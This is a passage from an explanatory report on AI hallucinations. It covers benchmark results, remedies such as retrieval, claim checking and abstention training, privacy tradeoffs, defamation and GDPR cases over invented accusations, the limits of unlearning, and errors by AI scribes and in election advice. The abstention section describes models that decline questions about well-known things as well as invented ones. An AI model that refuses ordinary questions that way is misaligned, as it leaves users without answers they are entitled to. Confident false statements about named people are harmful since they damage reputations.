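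The results for newer models are encouraging, with some exceptions. GPT-5.1 made two errors and Gemini 3 Pro made four. But Monperrus counted errors without dividing by the number of claims, so short answers had an advantage. The shortest response, from GPT-5-nano, had no errors, while the longest, from gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long and had the most. One Qwen model replied that no widely recognised person had Monperrus's name. He accepts this as true, but it gave the reader no information about him.

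He is also an easy subject because he has published a good deal and knows of nobody else with his name. The test therefore could not show whether models confuse people who share a name. None of the examples he lists accuses him of wrongdoing. Testing one biography can show that models invent details about a real, moderately documented person, but not how often they do so for people in general.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) instead asked models about things that do not exist. They cut up real terms and names and recombined the pieces into 62,411 plausible inventions, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any description of such a thing is false, so no reference answer is needed. The hallucination rate here is the share of all responses in which the model did not abstain.

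The wording of the question mattered a great deal across the 23 models tested. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, treated an invented term as real in 6% of responses when asked whether it existed, but in 42% when asked what it meant. The second question presupposes that the term exists, and models tended to answer as if it did. If the same applies to people, "When was Ines Duarte convicted?" is more likely to draw a false answer than "Has Ines Duarte ever been convicted?" This is an extrapolation, because the benchmark leaves out people's names.

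Larger models were not consistently safer. When asked what invented terms meant, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama answered as though the terms were real in 51% of cases, compared with 26% for the 8-billion version. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.) Specialist training had mixed effects. The rate on medical terms fell from 90% for Google's Gemma to 47% for a medical version of it, but the rate on legal terms rose from 64% for Mistral to 90% for SaulLM, a legal version. An agency that buys a specialist legal model for its benefits chatbot shouldn't assume that the model will make fewer of these errors.

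These tests measure the effect of fame only indirectly, by comparing rare and common real terms. Models' abstention rates on invented terms correlated strongly with their rates on rare terms (0.78) and only weakly with their rates on common ones (0.31). Models treat obscure things much as they treat things that don't exist. This fits the prediction that one-off facts are the hardest to get right, but the comparison measures whether models decline to answer, and a model can answer a question about an obscure subject correctly.

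None of these tests compares error rates by a person's name, country or language. In theory, models should make more errors about people who appear less often in the training text, which probably includes many people outside the English-speaking world. The omission is serious because the tests can't show how large any such gap is, or whether hallucination is also a form of bias.

### Errors that remedies can reach

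Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separated errors caused by a model's lack of knowledge from errors on questions it could answer correctly. They gave trivia questions to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and repeated each question in about ten other wordings, also varying the instructions and the settings that control randomness. For 62% of the questions a model first got wrong, at least one variation produced the right answer. For 36%, the model was wrong every time and never expressed doubt. For the remaining 2%, it never gave the right answer but expressed doubt at least once.

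The 36% are stable errors, which are the hardest to deal with. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Only the methods that used outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of the stable errors they flagged, about 20%. Seven methods based on signs of uncertainty missed roughly a third of all confident errors, stable or not, though some did much better than others.

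When Kim and colleagues added the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know" to the variations, the share of stable errors fell from 36% to 4%, while the share on which the model admitted doubt at least once rose from 2% to 32%. The methods based on uncertainty then missed half of the remaining stable errors, since a model that stays confident even when invited to admit ignorance shows very little uncertainty to detect.

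### Fetching documents and checking claims

Retrieval is meant to supply knowledge the model lacks. The system turns the user's question into a search, selects passages from the results, gives them to the model and asks it to answer from them. For Duarte's question about Saturday work, the search would ideally return the current regulation with its eight-hour limit. If the search returns nothing relevant, a well-designed system declines to answer.

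Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots to recognise that a term is invented, probably because the search finds no matches. They expect it to work less well for obscure subjects, where the search finds a few pages but the model misdescribes them. Searches in languages other than English may return too little, so that a model declines to answer questions about real things. Some groups could therefore lose more answers than others. Retrieval also doesn't prevent errors that arise after a successful search, such as merging two people with the same name or describing a court reporter as the defendant.

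Another remedy is to check the answer after the model has written it. A checker splits the text into short claims, looks for evidence for each, and removes or flags any it can't support. The sentence "Duarte, a former warehouse worker, hurt her back in March and receives a disability benefit" contains three or four such claims. For the summary of her phone interview, the evidence would be the recording, and a working checker would find nothing in it to support the sentence about daily walks for exercise.

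Removing claims that the source doesn't mention also removes true ones. That is right for an official record, but it can leave very little of a biography. Checking claims one at a time also misses true claims that are false in combination, as with the two women named Ines Duarte.

Automated checkers also make mistakes. Monperrus gave five models a list of known errors about himself and asked them to find those errors in the biographies. Gemini 3 Pro found 88% of them with very few false alarms, while GPT-4o-mini found 34%. This test was easier than detecting new falsehoods, which would not be on the list.

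Claim checking can also change what developers aim for. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work with the legal AI company Harvey, in which graders compare each document with its sources. One material hallucination reduces the score to zero, even if the document meets every other requirement. This scoring rule is much better than an average for work that decides somebody's case.

### Comparing several answers

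Another remedy is to ask a model the same question more than once, because guesses tend to vary. The experiment by Kalai and colleagues used the simplest form of this check. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, so asking twice would have revealed that it was guessing.

Semantic entropy turns this into a measurement. The system asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "3 July" and "July 3rd" count as one answer. It then calculates

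H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers all agree, H is 0. If eight give Duarte's former job as warehouse worker and two as nurse, H is about 0.7. Ten different answers give 3.3. The system declines, or warns the user, when H exceeds a chosen limit. Grouping by meaning is the important step, because a model can word one fact in ten ways without being unsure of it.

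A lower limit removes more wrong answers but also more right ones. The two-answer check removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones for Gemini 3 Pro, and 10 wrong answers and 3 right ones for Claude Opus 4.5. The method also takes more computation, since even the two-answer version needs three calls to the model (two answers and a comparison) instead of one.

Checking whether a model's answers agree misses any error that the model repeats. About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed the check, as did two thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's. Claude had already declined to answer about a third of the questions, so perhaps most of its easily detected guesses were gone before the check began. Agreement between answers is evidence that a model is consistent, and a model that firmly associates someone with the wrong crime will consistently repeat that error.

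### Training models to decline

The last main remedy changes the model itself. During post-training, developers can ask it questions with known answers and reward it by a rule like the one above, with a point for a right answer, nothing for declining and a deduction for an error. This makes the model more likely to answer where it is usually right and to say "I don't know" where it is usually wrong.

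Training a model to decline questions need not lose many right answers. GPT-6 Astra's rate on the Artificial Analysis test was just over half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy, although such training is only one possible reason. GPT-5-mini's results give a more direct estimate of the loss, because the same model took the same questions with and without an instruction to guess. When not told to guess, it declined some questions, which lost about 6 right answers per 100 questions but avoided about 56 wrong ones. Avoiding that many wrong answers is well worth losing a few right ones when the question is about a person's criminal record or benefit rules.

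A chatbot that declines too readily can also harm people. In Jung and Gonen's tests, the models that were best at rejecting invented things also declined more often when asked about well-known ones. Part of the success of these models, which included Llama 3.1 8B, came from a general tendency to decline. If the agency's chatbot declined every question about part-time work, it would not give Duarte a false rule, but she would still have to find the real one and might give up her job in the meantime to be safe.

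Training a model to decline also leaves the errors that it makes with high confidence. And an answer that begins by admitting ignorance can still include a falsehood. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining responses and found false information in 11. When asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", for example, Mistral replied that it was not a widely known incident. It then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport and gave a date, but an automatic grader would count the response as a success.

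### When protecting privacy adds errors

Duarte has an interest in models not making things up about her. This can conflict with her interest in models not revealing true information about her, such as her medical history.

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which is dangerous if a hospital trains one on patients' notes. The standard protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. It does this by capping how much each example can change the model's parameters during training and adding random noise to the total change. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and lower values protect more. Roughly, including or excluding one example can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 7 for ε = 2 and about 3,000 for ε = 8.

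In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained this way fills gaps in its knowledge with false statements. They further trained GPT-J, an older open model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were not in its original training data, with and without privacy protection. They then had it write articles on some of the same topics and measured the share of correct claims. For articles about AI, the share was 37.7% without protection, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The share was 32.9% before the extra training, so the stricter setting, ε = 8, wiped out the benefit of that training. For science articles, the drop was smaller, from 56.1% without protection to 53.5% at ε = 8.

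The gap was wider for a model that had privacy protection from the start of pretraining. Google's VaultGemma, with ε = 2, got 39.5% of its claims about science right, compared with 50.4% for a similar unprotected model. On AI topics, the figures were 43.2% and 51.9%.

These percentages come from an automated claim checker that agreed only modestly with human readers about whether a source supported a claim. The researchers therefore had five graduate students assess some of the AI articles. In the better articles, the students rated about 51% of claims as true without protection and 43% with it, a difference in the same direction as the checker's results.

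Noise seems to cause the problem by spreading the model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. It also makes individual facts harder to learn. In a separate experiment with invented facts and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the unprotected model learned a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, which is more often than nearly everything in a patient's notes appears. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even at 60 repetitions per pass.

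Protected models also tended to repeat the same false statements, so comparing several answers may not expose them. Retrieval poses its own privacy problem. Jung and Gonen point out that a hospital may not be able to let a model search the web while it handles confidential questions.

Ramesh and colleagues used small models and encyclopedia topics, and they did not train the models to decline to answer. They think such training could reduce the conflict but not remove it. A hospital might do better to keep Duarte's medical notes out of training and fetch them only for staff entitled to read them. The model would then not need to memorise her history, though someone would still have to check its summary against the notes.

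## False statements about named people, and the means of correcting them

Better training and checking reduce false statements about people but do not eliminate them. In the United States, someone who finds a false statement about themselves can sue for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages a person's reputation. In Europe, data protection law also lets people demand that a company correct or erase the data it holds about them. Defamation law developed around speakers who know what they said, and data protection law around records that a clerk can change, but a chatbot's answer comes from no such speaker or record.

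### Four American lawsuits

A US defamation plaintiff must show a false and defamatory statement of fact, publication to someone else, fault, and damage. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) points out that this framework assumes a human speaker. AI companies probably can't rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that the law doesn't protect a company from liability for text its own AI generates.

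Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows these suits, had counted nine in US courts by July 2026, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*. Four of them raise most of the legal difficulties.

| Case | What the plaintiff says the AI wrote | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | That he faced an accusation of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
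| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | That he had a criminal record and faced accusations of rape and sexual assault | Judge denied Google's motion to dismiss, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google, federal court in Illinois | That he is serving a life sentence for murdering three women | Part of the case survived a motion to dismiss, September 2026; amended complaint, October 2026 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | That the state attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales | Federal judge returned the case to state court, January 2026 |

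Only the Georgia court has considered evidence. It granted summary judgment, meaning that after both sides had exchanged evidence, it found nothing that needed a trial. On a motion to dismiss, by contrast, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Delaware's standard for surviving such a motion is especially low. In the Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams wrote that success need only be possible, not probable. Google does not contend that the statements about Starbuck are true, but no court has found that it defamed him.

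### Whether readers take the answer as fact

The Georgia case began when a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation. The summary included an invented accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host who speaks for the foundation, had embezzled its money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors and knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

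Judge Tracie Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating actual facts, and that the statement was not defamatory because Riehl did not believe it. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the order at length and notes that if warnings like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a claim, there is little point in anyone else suing.

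Google has used the same argument against James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. It says AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, are starting points for research and carry a notice that AI may make mistakes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the Illinois judge let the claim go ahead partly because the two sides dispute whether any notice appeared. In Delaware, Adams had no evidence before her of which warnings Google showed to which users. She added that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

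Riehl was about as well placed as anyone to spot the error, so his disbelief is weak evidence of how ordinary readers would react. A warning attached to every answer also doesn't help a reader identify the false ones. If a landlord asks a chatbot about Ines Duarte and reads that she has a fraud conviction, the notice at the bottom gives him no more reason to doubt the conviction than to doubt her home town. He may well decide it is safer to let the flat to somebody else.

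### Who received it

Unlike a newspaper article, which is the same for all readers and which anyone can find later, a chatbot's answer is written for one user, and normally only that user and the company can see it. Duarte might never learn why the landlord turned her down. People often discover false statements about themselves by asking a chatbot, but an answer given only to the person it describes does not count as publication, because nobody else has read it.

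Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, tried to close this gap with a response from Google's AI, which he alleges put the number of unique users given false statements about him at 2,843,917. Google objected that his whole case rests on the AI's unreliability. Adams accepted the figure for now, since she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour and could not rule out that the system tracks its users. The figure is still weak evidence, because it could easily be another hallucination. Google's logs would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can ask for them now that the case has reached discovery, when each side must hand over relevant material.

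He also says that two people approached him about accusations they had read in Google's AI output. His lawyer conceded in court that the two people would eventually have to be named and questioned, and that this could be a problem. Keene's position looks better on this point because his amended complaint names people who he says saw the same or similar results.

### Fault, and what notice changes

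A private person suing for defamation usually has to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Courts look for this knowledge in the people responsible for the publication. With a chatbot, usually nobody knew the statement was false, because no employee reads an answer before the user does.

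Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every error however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done differently. On actual malice, OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, which Walters did not rebut. Eric Goldman's blog calls judging OpenAI against industry practice a mixed bag, since a company that large more or less sets the practice.

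The companies' position is much harder to defend when a system repeats a falsehood that somebody has already reported to them. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Volokh's law blog, suggests that this might be enough to show actual malice by Google itself, whatever one thinks about its software's state of mind. White & Case lawyers, writing in Bloomberg Government, also expect courts to treat inaction after notice as evidence of recklessness.

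Starbuck alleges this sequence. He complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee corresponded with him. His lawyers' letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements dated from 14 August to 17 October. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes Google's public response that the claims mostly concern hallucinations in Bard, its earlier chatbot, and that it dealt with those hallucinations in 2023. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also describes the ruling as one about Bard. But all 22 statements came after Google had merged Bard into Gemini, and Starbuck uses the Bard episode only to show what Google knew.

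The court has not seen the two letters. Adams reasoned that they might have listed the same false statements and reached the people who could fix them, which is enough at this stage. At trial, Starbuck would need clear and convincing evidence that they did. He would also need more than his other argument for malice, that Google's AI "admitted" to a deliberate bias against him. A chatbot's account of its own design is about as unreliable as its account of Starbuck's criminal record. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before discovery.

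Keene says he complained on 27 and 31 May 2025 and that Google apologised privately, blaming an unknown error. According to his amended complaint, an AI Overview on 15 June 2026 again described him as sentenced to life without parole. It alleges that other AI Overviews in September called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" and added weapons to his old marijuana conviction. Google had not answered these allegations by mid-October.

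The new wording could be very important, because a letter about one false statement gives the company knowledge of that statement only. If the model then produces a different accusation, the company can say that nobody had told it about this one. The plaintiff can reply that repeated complaints about the same name put the company on notice of a fault in how its system handles that name, and that ignoring the fault is reckless. The plaintiff's argument seems better suited to a system that rarely repeats its wording, but it has not yet been tested on evidence in either the Delaware or the Illinois case.

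### Damage

Walters admitted in his deposition that he had suffered no actual damage, which was a separate reason he lost. He also could not get punitive damages, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Starbuck relies on emotional distress, describing fear of an attack on his family and citing earlier death threats. Adams found this sufficient for now, even under the law of Tennessee, Starbuck's home state, where courts do not presume damage.

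Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor, alleges that it lost sales because Google's AI falsely claimed the attorney general had sued it. According to the complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the AI cited four sources, none of which mentioned Wolf River. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. In March 2025 a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the false claim, even though the chief executive had assured the customer that it was untrue. A non-profit organisation ended projects worth about $174,000, citing lawsuits that did not exist.

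Volokh considers this case much stronger than the earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and can point to specific losses. The amounts are less certain, since the company documents about $388,000 in cancelled contracts but puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. It would have to show that false AI output, not ordinary competition, caused the difference.

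Google said that mistakes can happen with any new technology and that it had acted quickly to fix this one. PPC Land reports that a search in November 2025 still produced the claim about the attorney general. The only ruling so far concerns procedure. Google had 30 days to move the case to federal court and took almost three months, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

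Many claims of this strength may never reach a verdict. Starbuck settled an earlier suit against Meta in August 2025 and began advising the company on its AI. Nina Brown, a media law professor quoted by PPC Land, expects companies to settle whenever they look vulnerable. A settlement may suit the plaintiff, but it sets no precedent for later claimants to rely on.

### An order to stop in Germany

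Compensation does not stop a model from repeating a false statement. In June 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop spreading false claims in an AI Overview that had linked two publishers to scams. According to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026), Google had not corrected the output after the publishers sent a formal demand.

PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that Google argued it was only aggregating other people's information and that users could check the links. The judges disagreed because they considered the overview a self-contained statement, presented without warning readers that it might be unreliable. Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that the ruling is not final and that Google plans to appeal.

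An order like this is closer to what most people in Duarte's position would want. Google may not be able to obey it completely, because the order covers the claim and the model can produce the claim in many forms.

### Accuracy, correction and erasure in data protection law

A false statement about a person is easier to challenge under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) than as defamation, because the person does not have to show who read it or that it harmed them. Article 5 requires an organisation to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Articles 16 and 17 give the person the right to have the data corrected and, in some circumstances, erased. The regulation also applies in Norway, which is outside the EU but part of the European Economic Area.

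When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was, it produced a false account in which he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. The account correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons, and the age gap between them was close to the real one. The privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority. The *Complaint* (2025) asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model so that it produces accurate results about him. It also requests a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggests a fine.

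OpenAI warns users that its output may not accurately reflect real people. Such a warning helps the company in a defamation case, but noyb treats it as an admission that ChatGPT cannot meet the duty of accuracy. In May 2024, a task force of European regulators took the preliminary view that warnings are useful to ChatGPT's users but not sufficient to comply with the accuracy principle. This was not a decision against OpenAI.

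Regulators have decided few such complaints. Holmen's was still pending in late November 2026, twenty months after filing, and noyb lists no ruling. Ireland's Data Protection Commission now leads the case, although noyb had directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company to keep it in Norway, arguing that OpenAI's Irish office has no real control over the model. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) closed a different complaint against OpenAI, lodged with the Dutch authority 19 months earlier. An amicable resolution is an agreement, so it does not settle other people's complaints.

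Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several breaches of the GDPR. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports that the Court of Rome annulled that decision in March 2026. For now, Holmen has a clear legal right, but no authority has told him what OpenAI must do about it.

### Why there is no record to edit

If a benefits agency's database wrongly lists a conviction for someone, a clerk can find the entry and delete it. A language model has no such entry. It generates the false statement when it answers, using billions of parameters that each contribute to answers about many subjects.

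Deleting a source document may not help either. Nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime, so the training data probably contained no article about his "murders". The model more likely combined a few true details with a familiar kind of news story. In 2024 noyb had complained about a much simpler error, a wrong date of birth. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts.

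Regulators have not agreed on what this means in law. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, so people's rights apply to its inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, said that authorities must decide case by case whether a model contains personal data. If Hamburg is right, OpenAI could satisfy Holmen's rights with a filter. If the model does contain his personal data, he might be able to demand a change to its parameters.

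### Blocks, filters and retrieved facts

The crudest remedy is to block a person's name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Other names also triggered the error, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. He had threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely described him as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose.

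Blocking a person's name works immediately and doesn't require understanding the model. But it also removes every true statement about the person and affects everyone who shares the name. If two women are named Ines Duarte and only one has been convicted of a crime, blocking the name would stop the chatbot from discussing either of them. The block also leaves the model unchanged, so a misspelling or a description such as "the mayor in the bribery case" may still produce the false statement.

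An output filter is a narrower remedy, in which a second program reads each draft answer and withholds it if it links the person to the specific accusation. This leaves true information available, but someone must first report the accusation, and the filter must then recognise it in any wording. Even the best checker in Monperrus's test missed 12% of the errors it had been told to look for. A filter built on Keene's first complaint, about a life sentence for murder, might not catch the drug kingpin accusation.

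Retrieval can keep a model from repeating a false statement by giving it sources to draw on. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story about Holmen after it gained web search, and noyb attributes the change to the search. The complaint states only that the output may now be less likely, and notes that the original conversation still exists. The same model without search could presumably still produce the story. Retrieval also contributed to the false statements about Wolf River, for which Google's AI cited real pages about other companies.

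A company could go further and keep a file of confirmed corrections, which its system would fetch whenever one of the names came up. People would again have something like a record they could inspect and have changed. The file would need enough detail to tell one Ines Duarte from the other, so the company would have to store more personal data about people who may have asked it to store less.

### Changing the model itself

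Model editing changes one fact in a model by altering a small part of its parameters. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treated a middle layer of the model as a lookup table that takes an internal pattern for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and returns a pattern that leads to the answer, Paris. Their method calculates a change to that layer that makes the same subject lead to Rome instead, while disturbing other subjects as little as possible.

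Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that edited models often failed to update facts that follow from the changed one. An edited model might deny that Holmen has a conviction but still answer a question about which prison he is in. The "deleted" answer can also be recovered. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used editing to remove facts from GPT-J, then tried to extract them by rephrasing questions and reading the model's internal activity. They succeeded 38% of the time within a limited number of guesses.

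Unlearning is a more ambitious approach, meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. The reliable way is to retrain the model from scratch without those data, which is far too expensive to do for each complaint. Cheaper methods train the finished model to give the unwanted text a lower probability, usually while also training it on other text to preserve its general abilities.

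Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, a test of methods for making a model forget things it has learned. They taught models about 200 invented authors and then tried to make them forget some of these authors. Because the authors were invented, the researchers could compare the result with a model that had never seen the ones to be forgotten. None of the methods they tried came close enough to that model to count as effective.

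Information that seems to have been removed from a model can return when the model is compressed. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After the researchers rounded the parameters to four bits, a common way to make a model run on cheaper hardware, the models retained 83%. The methods had changed the parameters so little that rounding undid many of the changes. Most of the models in these editing and unlearning studies were small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to today's chatbots.

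Unlearning is unsuited to cases like Holmen's for a more basic reason. It removes the influence of documents, but his problem arose because the model was trained on hardly any documents about him. Removing the true ones would make the model guess more. Developers could instead train it not to call him a murderer, which is roughly what noyb is asking for, but it might then produce a different false claim about him.

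Training the model to decline questions about private people would cover falsehoods that nobody has reported yet, which neither a filter nor an edit can do. Users would seem to lose little, since few people have a good reason to rely on a chatbot's memory for facts about a private individual. This training would not help Starbuck or Keene, whom users can legitimately ask about, so a filter combined with confirmed facts seems better for them.

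These corrections don't reach copies outside the company's control. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can keep running that version, even after the developer releases a corrected one. Saved answers and screenshots also remain uncorrected.

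## False output in records, advice and court rulings

Ines Duarte's assessor used software that wrote that she walks every day for exercise. Duarte never used the software herself, and she may not learn about the sentence unless she asks for her file. Generated text can also reach people as advice about their rights, or as an invented precedent in someone else's legal argument.

### From speech to the case file

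A phone interview usually becomes a written record in two steps. A speech recognition model transcribes the audio, and a language model summarises the transcript. An official then copies the summary into the case file. The language model works from the transcript alone, so it treats a line invented by the speech recognition model as something the claimant said. If the agency deletes the recording, nobody can check the transcript against it.

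The best-known study of the first step concerns Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recognition model. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings. Many of the speakers have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The rate was higher for speakers with aphasia. Of the invented passages, 38% were harmful in themselves, for example because they added violence or implied false authority.

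Long pauses help to explain that gap. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in recordings with long pauses. It also describes a 2025 test in which a later version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech, often stock phrases like those in subtitles. People who stop to search for words leave more silence in a recording, so a claimant whose disability affects her speech is probably at greater risk of an invented sentence in her disability assessment.

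When 1% of clips contain invented text, the share of interviews affected can be much larger. An interview of 100 clips, each with an independent 1% chance of invented text, would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of containing some. Errors probably cluster in some recordings, so the real figure would be lower. Whisper has changed since 2024, but developers have trained other speech recognition models on its transcripts, and those models may have the same fault.

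### Notes in medicine, social work and policing

An AI scribe drafts a clinical note from the audio of a medical consultation. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used one for two months in 2024 and rated 356 of its drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) reports that 11.5% of the drafts contained a hallucination and 18% left out something the doctor would have included. In 5.3% of the drafts, an error could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly listed diabetes among a patient's conditions. Another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. The doctors rated notes of their own consultations from memory, typically about four hours later, so they may have missed plausible inventions.

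In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. They collected suspected errors and had two AI models try to refute each one. After this check, 31.3% of the 565 notes had at least one confirmed error. Many errors involved allergies or medication. In notes of phone calls, the scribes also recorded what patients had said about themselves as findings from a physical examination. A similar mistake in Duarte's file would record her own account of her walking as the assessor's observation, which a later reader would find much harder to question.

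The one-in-three figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction to the AI reviewers, the share of suspected errors the reviewers confirmed ranged from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of sampled notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. A vendor could therefore advertise very different error rates depending on the standard it chose.

AI notes should be compared with doctors' own notes, which also contain mistakes. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study in which AI notes consistently scored lower, especially for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The scores measure overall quality and don't show which notes contained more invented information. In Ontario, the auditor general found that AI scribes recommended by the provincial government had invented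 referrals for blood tests and therapy, according to the blog Crooks and Liars (2026).

Social workers use similar tools, and their notes can affect whether a child stays with a parent or an older person gets help at home. CARE (2026), a British charity, reports that 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care. It also mentions official records containing false warnings of suicidal thoughts. The main British evidence comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. According to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), the institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in 2025. Interviews can show what kinds of error occur, but not how often.

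*Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that interviewees disagreed about how accurate AI transcription tools were and who was responsible for oversight. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in Professional Social Work Magazine, reports the institute's warning that individual social workers could face legal consequences for inaccurate notes. That seems a poor arrangement if the employer chose the tool and sets the caseload that determines how much time social workers have to check the notes.

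Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), drawing on the Guardian, reports that a police officer in an English assault case gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim personal statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. These statements tell the court how a crime has affected someone. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but dismissed the offender's application to challenge his four-year sentence. Copilot was following the officer's instructions, so a lower hallucination rate would not have helped. The statement could have misrepresented the mother and lengthened the offender's sentence, though neither of them had used the software.

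### Advice that makes people give up a right

When an agency refuses a claim, it normally issues a decision that the claimant can challenge, but someone who gives up a right because of a chatbot's answer has no decision to appeal. When Duarte left her Saturday job, the agency had made no decision and had no reason to know she had left. These losses will not appear in statistics on refusals and appeals.

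Voting is a good test of such advice because the rules differ between places and a voter cannot make up for a missed election. Gardner (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US midterms in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test and took the questions from popular Google searches. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers had such errors, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

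NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) includes responses from the developers of the two worst performers. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

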